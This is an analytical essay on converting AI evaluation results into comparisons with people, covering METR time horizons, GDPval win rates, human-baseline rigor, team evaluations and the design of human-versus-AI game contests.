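*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. This correction and the previous one, which lowers horizons, might roughly offset each other for Opus 4.6, but both are too uncertain for us to rely on that.

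The choice of tasks matters as much. Opus 4.6's published horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, but it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only tasks it has kept private. Nearly all of that fall comes from removing the five public RE-Bench tasks. For most other models, excluding the public tasks changes the horizon by 5 to 10 percent. Opus 4.6 probably hadn't memorised those tasks, so the fall mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

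The post *How to game the METR plot* had made a similar complaint about the older suite. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon significantly. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning jobs, which AI companies train their models to do.

METR's published 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the private-task figure. The interval looks wider in hours than in rating points. At the slope METR fitted to this model, each doubling of the horizon adds about 72 rating points, so the interval covers about 260 points. An evenly contested chess match of 28 games leaves a similar amount of uncertainty in the players' rating difference. The drop from 12 hours to 7 is only about 50 points.

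### Is a longer task a harder one?

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and comparing it with human time. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

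Reading time may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If reading takes five minutes, a six-minute task contains one minute of actual work and a ten-minute task contains five, so the second task involves five times as much work but takes less than twice as long.

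How long a task takes also depends on what the person already knows. METR gave contractors real programming jobs from one of its own projects and compared their times with those of the people who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Three AI models never succeeded at it in about 30 attempts, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A model with a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times would have a horizon of 7 to 24 minutes based on maintainers' times.

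In other kinds of work, an hour of human time can represent a very different level of difficulty for AI. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. The METR note leaves this unexplained.

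### The time horizon of a person

The same method can estimate a time horizon for the people who supplied the times. Kwa and colleagues expected it to be around eight hours, because that was the longest the contractors could be paid to work on a task, but the result was about 1.5 hours. GPT-5's horizon in 2025 was already longer, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because so many people gave up.

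The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the human results anyway, by finding the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's contractors. This is the point where the model's curve crosses the human one. The argument is reasonable. Human success falls on METR's curve as tasks get longer, so it seems unfair to require an AI to succeed half the time at month-long tasks before calling it human-level. GPT-5 crossed the human curve at about 4.5 hours, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 440 minutes (about 7.3 hours), and Claude Opus 4.5 at 444 billion minutes (about 840,000 years).

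On one-minute tasks, Opus 4.5 leads the contractors by about 130 rating points. Its curve falls slightly faster than theirs, so it loses about 3.5 points each time the task length doubles, and the lead lasts for about 38 doublings. A tiny change in either slope would multiply or divide the task length at which the lead disappears by a thousand.

The post then assumes that better-motivated people would succeed at 50 percent of 16-hour tasks, where the contractors' curve gives 22 percent. The model now loses about 25 points per doubling, its lead runs out after five doublings, and the crossing point falls to 35.9 minutes. Here are the success rates that the published slopes and horizons imply:

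| Human time for the task | Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's contractors | Assumed better-motivated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 74% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 38% | 62% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 22% | 50% |

The crossing point ranges from 36 minutes to 444 billion minutes, but the rows of the table change much less. Against METR's contractors, the model is about 100 to 120 points ahead at every task length in the table. Against the better-motivated people, it's about 30 points ahead on 15-minute tasks and 120 points behind on 16-hour ones. Comparing success rates at a stated task length, or the rating gap they imply, uses the same data but avoids dividing by a near-zero difference between slopes.

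Even so, the rating gap depends on how hard the humans tried, by up to 220 points at 16 hours. The low human figure at that length is especially weak evidence, because few people could finish a 16-hour task in the eight hours they were paid for. The post's author accepts that its figure of 444 billion minutes should not be taken literally and calls for better human data, but still argues that the contractors, despite their faults, are a better standard for "human-level" than a fixed 50 percent.

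### Why METR trusts the trend more than the level

METR's main defence is that the growth rate matters more than any one model's horizon. In a note, the lead author estimates Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But task lengths in the suite vary by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times have little effect on the slope of a trend fitted across all of them.

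Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose 39-minute horizon was about eight doublings short of a working month. If the true horizon were half as long, models would reach a month only one doubling later, a delay of 0.6 years. If horizons doubled half as fast, the delay would be 4.8 years. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the defence. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. By contrast, a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

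The growth rate would be wrong if the errors changed with task length. The METR note acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no human measurements, so a consistent misjudgement of their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that stronger contractors may have taken the harder tasks, and METR's public data can't rule this out. Horizons also rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 39 for o1 mostly within the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so the rise took less improvement than a tenfold increase elsewhere would have.

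An error that changes every task's human time by the same factor cancels out when AI models are compared with each other, but not when a model is compared with people. Switching from contractors' times to those of people five times faster would leave the doubling time unchanged but cut a two-hour horizon to 24 minutes. The defence therefore supports claims about how fast AI is improving much better than claims that a model can do two hours of a given person's work.

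### The end of the old suite

By 2026 METR was running short of tasks that the best models couldn't solve. Understanding AI explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. A model that solved every task would have no finite horizon, which is the same problem as a perfect score in chess. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

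METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and assessed public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

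Longer tasks add the difficulty needed to test strong models, which the old suite lacked, but they also make human working times harder to check. METR could compare its researchers' time estimates with actual times only for tasks that somebody had finished under timed conditions. Most of those estimates were right to within a factor of four, but that may not hold for tasks that take weeks.

### OpenAI's 46 percent

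OpenAI published a comparable figure from its own work in the same week. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

METR's formula converts these rates into horizons. With 2.8 hours as the middle of the range and a slope of 0.8, the agents' horizon rose from 37 minutes in March to 2.3 hours in October. This is a gain of about 180 rating points, and the horizon doubled every 3.7 months. With a slope of 0.6, it doubled every 2.8 months. Both are close to the four-month doubling that Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier plot, though staff may have handed over different kinds of tasks in October than in March.

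The levels agree much less well. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model from February, predicts about 70 percent success on 2.8-hour tasks, but eight months later OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 46 percent. One likely reason is that the two companies' task lengths refer to different people's working time. If OpenAI's estimate refers to its own researchers, who know the code, and they work five times as fast as METR's contractors, the same tasks would take the contractors 14 hours. METR's curve predicts 48 percent success on tasks of that length. The close match is partly luck, because the factor could as easily be 2 or 18, and the two figures describe different companies' models.

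OpenAI's tasks also come from daily work, while METR's are self-contained and automatically scored. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or mistakes that can't be undone, and found that each one lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Selection could raise the success rate on OpenAI's tasks, because researchers have little reason to give an agent tasks they expect it to fail.

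In OpenAI's figures, the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. If both kinds of task took people equally long, the gap between them would be about 420 rating points. At a slope of 0.8, the time people need would have to differ by a factor of 20 to produce a gap that large.

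## Judged work and human baselines: GDPval and the 2025 review

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but somebody has to judge whether a legal memo or a sales presentation is any good. For *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare a model's work with another professional's without knowing which was which. The Elo formula easily turns the resulting win rate into a rating difference, but it is much harder to tell from that difference where the model stands among professionals.

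### Tasks and graders

The team started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 percent of US economic output. From these it chose 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. Experienced professionals then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs and supplied a finished piece of work for each. One task is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The published win rates come from 220 of the tasks, five per occupation.

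The GDPval paper gives three different averages for how long a task takes a professional: 7 hours in the introduction, 404 minutes in the cost analysis and 9.5 hours in a table of the 220 tasks, where the median is 5 hours. The professionals estimated these times themselves, and reviewers from the same occupations checked them.

Graders also came from the same occupation as the task. They saw the request, its reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work, and took over an hour per comparison. Each model made three attempts at each task and three people graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. The nine comparisons for each task all use the same professional's work, so they are not independent. For a win rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin is about 2 percentage points (15 rating points) if the nine are unrelated and 7 percentage points (46 rating points) if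 they always agree.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

Two graders looking at the same attempt agreed 71 percent of the time. The team scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the professional or 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two verdicts. Graders who tossed coins would agree 50 percent of the time. If there were no ties and every grader had the same chance of picking the better work, 71 percent agreement would mean that this chance was about 82 percent, so a model whose work was always better would win only about 82 percent of comparisons. Real graders probably err less when the gap in quality is large. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest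 to tell from a professional's.

### Results, with and without ties

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues called this "just over half" in the original paper and later corrected it to just under half. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives April 2026 scores for several newer models.

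These percentages count a tie as a full win for the model, while the rating formula counts it as half. The conversion therefore depends on how many comparisons were ties. The last column assumes 20 percent:

| Model | Wins or ties | Rating lead over the professionals, no ties | Rating lead, 20% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | −79 | −157 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | −17 | −88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | +125 | +51 |
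| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | +155 | +77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | +244 | +150 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | +275 | +173 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | +300 | +190 |

Counting ties as wins also raises the score at which the two sides are equal. If 20 percent of comparisons between equals are ties, each side wins 40 percent and therefore wins or ties 60 percent. A conference poster on *GDPval* nevertheless compares wins plus ties with a parity line of 50 percent. The research group Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone, so readers can calculate the share of ties and correct for it.

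### What a 50 percent win rate means

A model that wins exactly half its comparisons, with no ties, is as good as the median professional if professionals' skills are spread evenly above and below the average. Their skills may not be spread that way.

In one hypothetical occupation, three quarters of the professionals are slightly worse than the model and lose to it 60 percent of the time. The other quarter are much better and lose only 20 percent of the time. The model's overall win rate is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 percent, although it is better than 75 percent of the professionals. In a second occupation, a quarter of the professionals are much worse than the model and lose 80 percent of the time, while the rest are slightly better and lose 40 percent of the time. The overall win rate is again 50 percent, but the model is better than only 25 percent of the professionals.

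Away from 50 percent, the percentile is uncertain even if skills follow the normal curve. It depends on how much professionals differ in skill, compared with the noise in a single comparison. Noise here means everything that changes from one comparison to the next, such as a professional's good and bad days or a grader's taste. The table shows the model's percentile among professionals for three win rates:

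| Noise, compared with the spread in skill | 50% win rate | 70% win rate | 85% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50th | 70th | 85th |
| Equal to the spread | 50th | 77th | 93rd |
| Three times the spread | 50th | 95th | 99.9th |

Noise pulls every win rate towards 50 percent, so the noisier the comparisons are, the better a model must be to win 85 percent of them. A model that wins 85 percent could be as skilled as a good professional or better than nearly every professional. The agreement between graders isn't enough to tell which, because it measures only one source of noise and doesn't measure how much the professionals differ in skill.

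Comparing professionals with one another would help show what a model's win rate implies about its skill. Take a professional who is better than 84 percent of colleagues, one standard deviation above the average. If noise in the comparisons equals the spread in skill, that person beats colleagues 76 percent of the time, and a model that beats them 70 percent of the time is less skilled than that person. If noise is three times the spread, the same person wins only 62 percent of the time, and the model is more skilled.

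GDPval's published win rates compare models with professionals, not professionals with each other. Adding a second professional's work for each of the 220 tasks would not be very expensive. It would cost about $79,000 at the paper's figure of $361 per task. Grading each new pair three times, at $86 per grading, would add about $57,000. Each new professional should do all five tasks in their occupation, since a single win or loss per person is weak evidence of who is consistently better.

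### Seven hours against five minutes

The rating leads above also include the effect of very different working conditions. In the cost analysis, professionals took 90 times as long as GPT-5, which works out to about four and a half minutes for the model. The professional had also written the task and knew the job behind it. Each task went through an average of five human reviews, with revisions between them, whereas the model submitted its attempt without feedback. All of this should make the professional's work harder to beat.

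GDPval's requests favoured the model because they contained nearly everything needed, whereas real assignments often leave people to find out what the client wants. Graders rated 89 percent of the requests as well specified. When the team cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Only GPT-5 took this test, however, and a professional who had not written the task might have done worse by just as much, or might have known from experience what to look for.

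A second professional working from the written request alone would therefore be useful here too. If the task's author usually beat that person, the difference would roughly measure the author's advantage, and one could subtract it from the comparison with the model.

Presentation also affects the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48 percent of comparisons on PowerPoint files, and The Decoder suggests that neat formatting may earn points even when the content is no better. Prompting GPT-5 to check its layouts and avoid common formatting errors raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, or about 36 rating points, with no change to the model itself. Graders were right to penalise such errors, because a professional would not forward a report with black squares in it.

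### A ranking without professionals

Patwardhan and colleagues list as an advantage of GDPval that it has no upper limit, because stronger models could replace the professionals as opponents once the win rate gets too high. This has now roughly happened. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, has no win rate against professionals but gives ratings from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include neither measure.

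Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866. The ratings come from blind comparisons between models, with one DeepSeek model fixed at 1600, and the top 15 entries are all models. Like the rankings of language models in board games, the list does not show how far any model is above or below a person.

Models that have also faced professionals could be used to estimate the professionals' rating on this list, but the estimates from two of them differ widely. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.5 has 1494 points on version 2 of the list and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 962. If ties count as wins, GPT-5.5 is 300 points ahead of the professionals, which puts them at 1194. Gemini is 125 points ahead, which puts them at 837. Claude Fable 5, at 1760, would then lead the professionals by about 570 points on the first estimate or 920 on the second.

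The two evaluations may have given the models different tools and settings, and ties may account for some of the disagreement. Noise among human graders could also have reduced GPT-5.5's measured lead over the professionals. Whatever the cause, the error from choosing one bridge over the other is far larger than the margin of about 25 points that Artificial Analysis reports for its ratings.

### How well other benchmarks measure people

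GDPval describes its professionals in unusual detail. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, which measure how a sample of people did on a test that AI systems also take. They used a checklist covering each baseline's design, recruitment, test administration, analysis and documentation. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons, although developers often call models "superhuman" based on such comparisons.

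A small sample alone can make such a claim unreliable. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average over five people has a 95 percent margin of about 19 points, while an average over 50 has one of about 4. A model's 10-point lead over the human average would therefore be clear with 50 people but not with five. Even the average over 50 people would be a poor baseline if they rushed, misunderstood the instructions or came from the wrong population.

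*HumanVQA* (2026), a later audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that test models on images and text, shows how often basic facts about human baselines are missing. Of these reports, 49 have a human baseline and 47 give it a numerical score, but only one mentions a time limit for the people and only one gives the screen resolution. A person looking at a chart for ten seconds may miss details that are obvious after two minutes, so a human score is difficult to interpret when the time limit isn't reported.

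*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, overlaps with Wei and colleagues' checklist. For a human baseline, it calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another reference point.

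The revised GDPval paper has an appendix on its human participants, which makes it possible to apply the main items:

| Item | What GDPval did |
|---|---|
| Number and qualifications | At least five people per occupation, each with at least four years' experience and 14 on average |
| Recruitment | Job postings and direct outreach; about 10% of applicants passed the screening |
| Effort | At least $40 an hour, quality checks and occasional bonuses for doing more work |
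| Instructions and tools | Training calls for task writers; people and models used different interfaces |
| Order of tasks | Not randomised; people chose how many to do in a session |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals for the results |

GDPval does well on most of these. No author of the paper was a participant or grader, and pay did not depend on how the models did. It is weaker on the points that matter for a percentile. The screening favoured people with promotions and management experience, so the median participant was probably better than the median member of the occupation. Confidence intervals that resample the grades also can't show how much the win rate would have changed if different professionals had done the tasks.

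*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) goes further and calls for tests designed specifically for AI. The objection applies most strongly to exams, where a high score is supposed to indicate a broader ability. An exam that predicts how well a person will practise law may not predict how well a model will. The objection applies less to GDPval because its tasks are samples of the work itself. Even so, a model that draws up a good contract from a complete brief may still be bad at finding out what the client needs.

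### Should evaluation measure teams instead?

Other critics want people to work with AI systems in evaluations rather than compete against them. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", where a person and an AI system solve a task together. They argue that these are more realistic and can directly measure qualities such as helpfulness and whether people can understand the system. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues made a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They think testing AI for superhuman performance without human help implicitly makes replacing people the goal, and so steers developers away from systems that complement people.

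The Stanford Digital Economy Lab writes the result of such a test as

Y = f(K, L)

Here Y is the team's performance, K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes a person spends. Each model has its own f. Suppose model A wins 60 percent of comparisons alone and 65 percent with an hour of a professional's help, while model B wins 50 percent alone and 75 percent with the same help. A ranks first when the models work alone, but a firm whose staff will work with the model should choose B.

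Patwardhan and colleagues made a rough estimate for teams. They assumed that a professional tries the model, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and does the task alone if the model's work is not good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

where w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5 they used its win rate of 39 percent, which gives about 360 minutes instead of 404. The professional finishes 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5 percent, the professional would be slower than without any help.

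If w rose to GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent and the other times stayed the same, the professional would be 2.3 times as fast. Even a perfect model would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. Making the work easier to check could therefore soon help more than raising the win rate. A contest between model and professional would not show this.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises good work, although graders agreed only 71 percent of the time. It also treats any work that loses to the professional's as unusable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23 percent of ratings they preferred the model's. Watching people use the models would replace these assumptions with measurements.

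Direct comparisons are still necessary. A team's score includes the person's skill, so to find out what the model added, we also need the same person's score without it. In the formula, setting L to zero gives the model alone and setting K to zero gives the person alone, so team tests extend the direct comparison more than they replace it. A company deciding whether to let a model send out work unchecked also needs to know how often the model fails without help, as does a regulator with the same concern.

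Cost is another reason. GDPval can reuse the professionals' 220 pieces of work for every new model, so the only added cost is grading. A team test needs people to do the tasks again with each model, and anyone who repeats a task will be faster the second time. Simulating the human half of a team would make such tests cheaper to develop, but the Stanford lab acknowledges that there is no widely trusted way to do it.

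However, it may become harder to collect new scores from people working alone. The forum post *Cyborg evals* argues that software engineers now depend so heavily on AI that timing them without it gives misleading results. In its example, a task that took people 8 hours without AI in 2024 now takes them 20. On METR's scale, a model that solved such tasks would appear to have a horizon two and a half times as long, only because the people had become slower. Researchers who want unaided human baselines have good reason to collect them soon and to record how much each participant normally relies on AI.

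## How to design a contest whose result can be converted

Converting a result means estimating what the score would have been under other conditions, so organisers have to record the conditions they used. Wei and colleagues' checklist covers the people in a human baseline. For the contest itself, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven respects in which a game between a person and an AI can be unfair. The last column adds what an organiser could write down for each:

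| Dimension | Do both sides have the same... | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Input | information, in the same form? | Screen image or list of objects; how much of the map is visible |
| Output | actions, speed and precision? | Reaction delay, average and peak action rates |
| Experience | amount of practice? | Training games; the person's earlier games against the program |
| Knowledge | reference material? | Opening books, endgame tables, records of the opponent's games |
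| Compute | computing power? | Hardware, positions searched, cost |
| Psychology | exposure to fear and fatigue? | Prize money, session length, rest |
| Common sense | everyday knowledge? | Instructions and practice rounds |

Human sports usually regulate only input and output, for example with weight classes, and treat the rest as skill. Spectators praise a player for calculating further ahead or staying calm, but may call the same advantages unfair in a program.

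### AlphaStar's camera and OpenAI Five's heroes

In StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, people see only the part of the map that their camera shows. Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar at first read a list of units and their properties directly from the game and could observe the whole map at once, except for areas out of sight of its own units and buildings (DeepMind, 2019). It won ten games in a row against two professionals, TLO and MaNa. DeepMind then made it move a camera as a person does, and MaNa won the next game, which was live.

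The results don't establish that the camera made a difference. By the one-in-twenty rule, ten straight wins imply a lead of at least 183 rating points, and a single loss is compatible with a lead of up to 511. The same lead, such as 300 points, could therefore explain both results.

AlphaStar's speed is just as hard to judge. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* reports that the program had a 350-millisecond delay and averaged 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. An average rate is not enough to convert the result, even though these figures make the program look handicapped. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that such counts ignore mouse accuracy, camera control and the difference between combat and other actions. A program that never misclicks also gets more out of each action.

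*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that a later version of the program had to use the camera and that its action rate was capped, with peaks well below those of people. DeepMind (2019) reports that it played on the official server, with the same maps and conditions as everyone else, and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. The January games had used one map and one of the game's three races. The later design needs much less conversion because the program earned its rank in games against rated people under their usual conditions.

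OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls one hero. The program could see the health and attack strength of every unit in sight at once, while a person has to click on each unit to check them. It could also specify an ability, a target and a delay in a single command. Its reaction time was 200 milliseconds, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts typical human visual reaction time at about 250 milliseconds.

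Early matches also simplified the game. OpenAI later dropped most of these restrictions but kept the limited choice of heroes. Converting a result with few heroes to the full game requires some games with more heroes, because the program might play the missing heroes badly.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, then won 99.4 percent of its competitive games against the public over four days. That win rate implies a lead of 888 points over its average opponent, but OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins for OpenAI Five. If people abandoned games they would have won, and these made up just 1 percent of all games, the lead falls to 716. One team also won ten games in a row, which would be practically impossible if every team had a 0.6 percent chance of winning each game. Organisers should therefore report abandoned games separately and publish results by opponent.

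### Equal conditions or measured ones

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial player that is essentially a flesh-and-blood human. The problems with equalising conditions support this conclusion. A person given all of the program's tables and search tools could end up simply playing the program's moves. If organisers instead banned every technique that looks like mere calculation, no program could ever earn credit for a win.

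A contest's result can be converted even if the conditions favour one side, as long as the size of the advantage is measured. In chess, White has the advantage of moving first, but this is worth only about 35 rating points and players alternate colours, so it does not undermine the ratings. An organiser could likewise measure the advantage of seeing the full map by having the same program play with and without that view.

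This reply works only for conditions that someone can vary. Nobody can give a program stage fright, and Canaan and colleagues note that adding random errors at tense moments would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. A person also can't play as many practice games as a program. The practical choice is to count these differences as part of the program's skill and to say so. Even then, the converted rating measures skill at only one game. Canaan and colleagues mainly object to inferring human-level intelligence from such a result, and converting the result doesn't make that inference valid.

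### Adjusting the handicap until the scores are even

Games give the most precise ratings when the two sides win about equally often, and one way to achieve this is to change the handicap as results come in. Traditional ten-game matches in Go did this. When one player got four wins ahead, the other had to take a larger handicap. For example, instead of alternating colours, the weaker player might take Black in two games out of three. There was no komi to compensate White, so moving first gave Black an advantage.

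Continuing a contest until one player leads by four wins removes much of the luck. If there are no draws, the stronger player's odds of getting four wins ahead first are the fourth power of their odds in one game. A 100-point advantage gives odds of 1.8 to 1 in one game, but 10 to 1 of reaching a four-win lead first. A four-win lead can still come from luck. If two equal players play ten games, there is a 45 percent chance that one of them will lead by four at some point.

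Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has a faster method called a staircase. To find the quietest tone a person can hear, the experimenter lowers the volume after each tone the person hears and raises it after each one they miss. The volume settles around the level that the person hears half the time. In a contest, the organiser would raise the handicap after each win by the program and lower it after each loss. The average handicap, excluding the first few games, estimates the break-even handicap.

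A second staircase can measure what the handicap is worth in rating points. If the handicap rises only after two straight wins and falls after any loss, it settles where the program has an even chance of winning twice in a row, which means a win rate of 71 percent, or a 153-point rating lead. Suppose a Go program breaks even with a professional when it gives 20 points of komi, and wins 71 percent of games when it gives 14. The six extra points of komi are then worth 153 rating points between these two players. Komi suits this method because it can change by one point at a time, whereas each extra stone is worth about 14 points.

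The sponsors of Shin's match with KataGo may try something similar over several years. Morse told Lantz that if next year's settings are stronger and Shin wins again, the next step could be a game without stones or komi, with KataGo's extra thinking time and handicap mode switched off again. That step would change three conditions at once. At three games a year, thirty games would take ten years, and Shin and KataGo would both change in that time. Even then, a score near even would leave a margin of error of about 125 rating points.

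### The same players under several conditions

To find out how much each condition contributes, the same people can play the same program under every combination of conditions, which statisticians call a crossed design. Suppose 20 people with an average rating of 2500 play an invented program at knight odds and at rook odds, in blitz and in slow games. The program always moves at the same speed, so only the people get more time. The table gives the program's score, with the equivalent rating lead in brackets:

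| Odds | Blitz | Slow games | Cost of slow play to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 76% (+200) | 36% (−100) | 300 points |
| Rook | 64% (+100) | 15% (−300) | 400 points |

Slow play lowers the program's rating by 300 points at knight odds and 400 at rook odds, so no single time correction fits both. If the organiser had skipped the slow games at rook odds and added up the other two effects, they would have predicted a score of 24 percent instead of 15.

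If the same people play under every condition, errors in their ratings affect every score equally and cancel out when the scores are compared. The errors may not have cancelled in Leela's games at rook odds, because different people played the blitz and the slow games. Each person should also play the conditions in random order. Otherwise, people who start with blitz may do better in the slow games simply because they have got used to the program.

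Separate rating lists do not provide this kind of comparison, even when the same program appears on both. The chess engine Stockfish 17.1 has a rating of almost 3800 on a blitz list and about 3600 on a rapid one. *Real engine ELO* (Kominek, 2026) explains that these lists are unconnected pools of players, so both ratings can be right. The 200-point gap does not show that Stockfish plays better with less time. Games between a copy with blitz time and a copy with rapid time would measure how much the extra time helps.

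A crossed design needs many games to show that one condition changes the effect of another. In the invented example, each of the four combinations would need about 250 games, assuming no draws, before the difference between 300 and 400 points exceeded its margin of error.

These games still don't give the program's level without odds, and at full strength it would win nearly every even game. Weakened copies that examine fewer positions can act as bridging players, because they lose often enough for their even games to be informative. Suppose two such copies play the same people in slow games:

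| Version | Even games | Knight odds | Cost of the knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker copy | 64% (+100) | 15% (−300) | 400 points |
| Stronger copy | 85% (+300) | 24% (−200) | 500 points |
| Full strength | not informative | 36% (−100) | 600 points, if the trend continues |

If the trend continues, the full-strength program is 500 points above the people in even games, at 3000. With a few hundred games under each condition, this extrapolation would be uncertain by 200 to 300 points either way. A weakened copy may also make different kinds of mistakes from the full program, and playing more games would not correct for this difference.

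### Linking results through shared tasks

Competitors who never meet can still be compared if they attempt some of the same tasks. Exam boards use this method, called test equating, when two versions of an exam share some questions. If this year's students do better than last year's on the shared questions, they are probably stronger. Any further difference in total scores comes from the difficulty of the other questions.

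Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to AI models that took different benchmarks. They predict each score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The team fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so that the remaining models would have more benchmarks in common.

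The zero point is arbitrary, as with Elo ratings, but here the size of the unit is arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5 on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it would predict 23 and 88 percent. The same capability gap therefore corresponds to very different score gaps and has no fixed value in Elo points.

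The method can compare models that share no benchmark, as long as other models connect them. It assumes that one number describes each model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Several Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tend to show the reverse. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that ran the models with different software, so the capability estimates partly reflect the effect of that software.

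The scale has no direct link to people. Ho and colleagues connect it to human working time through METR's time horizons, using the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is a model's capability and the result is its horizon in minutes. The formula fits well overall, but it gives GPT-5 about 181 minutes, compared with METR's 137. Overestimating C by 0.1 raises the horizon by 45 percent.

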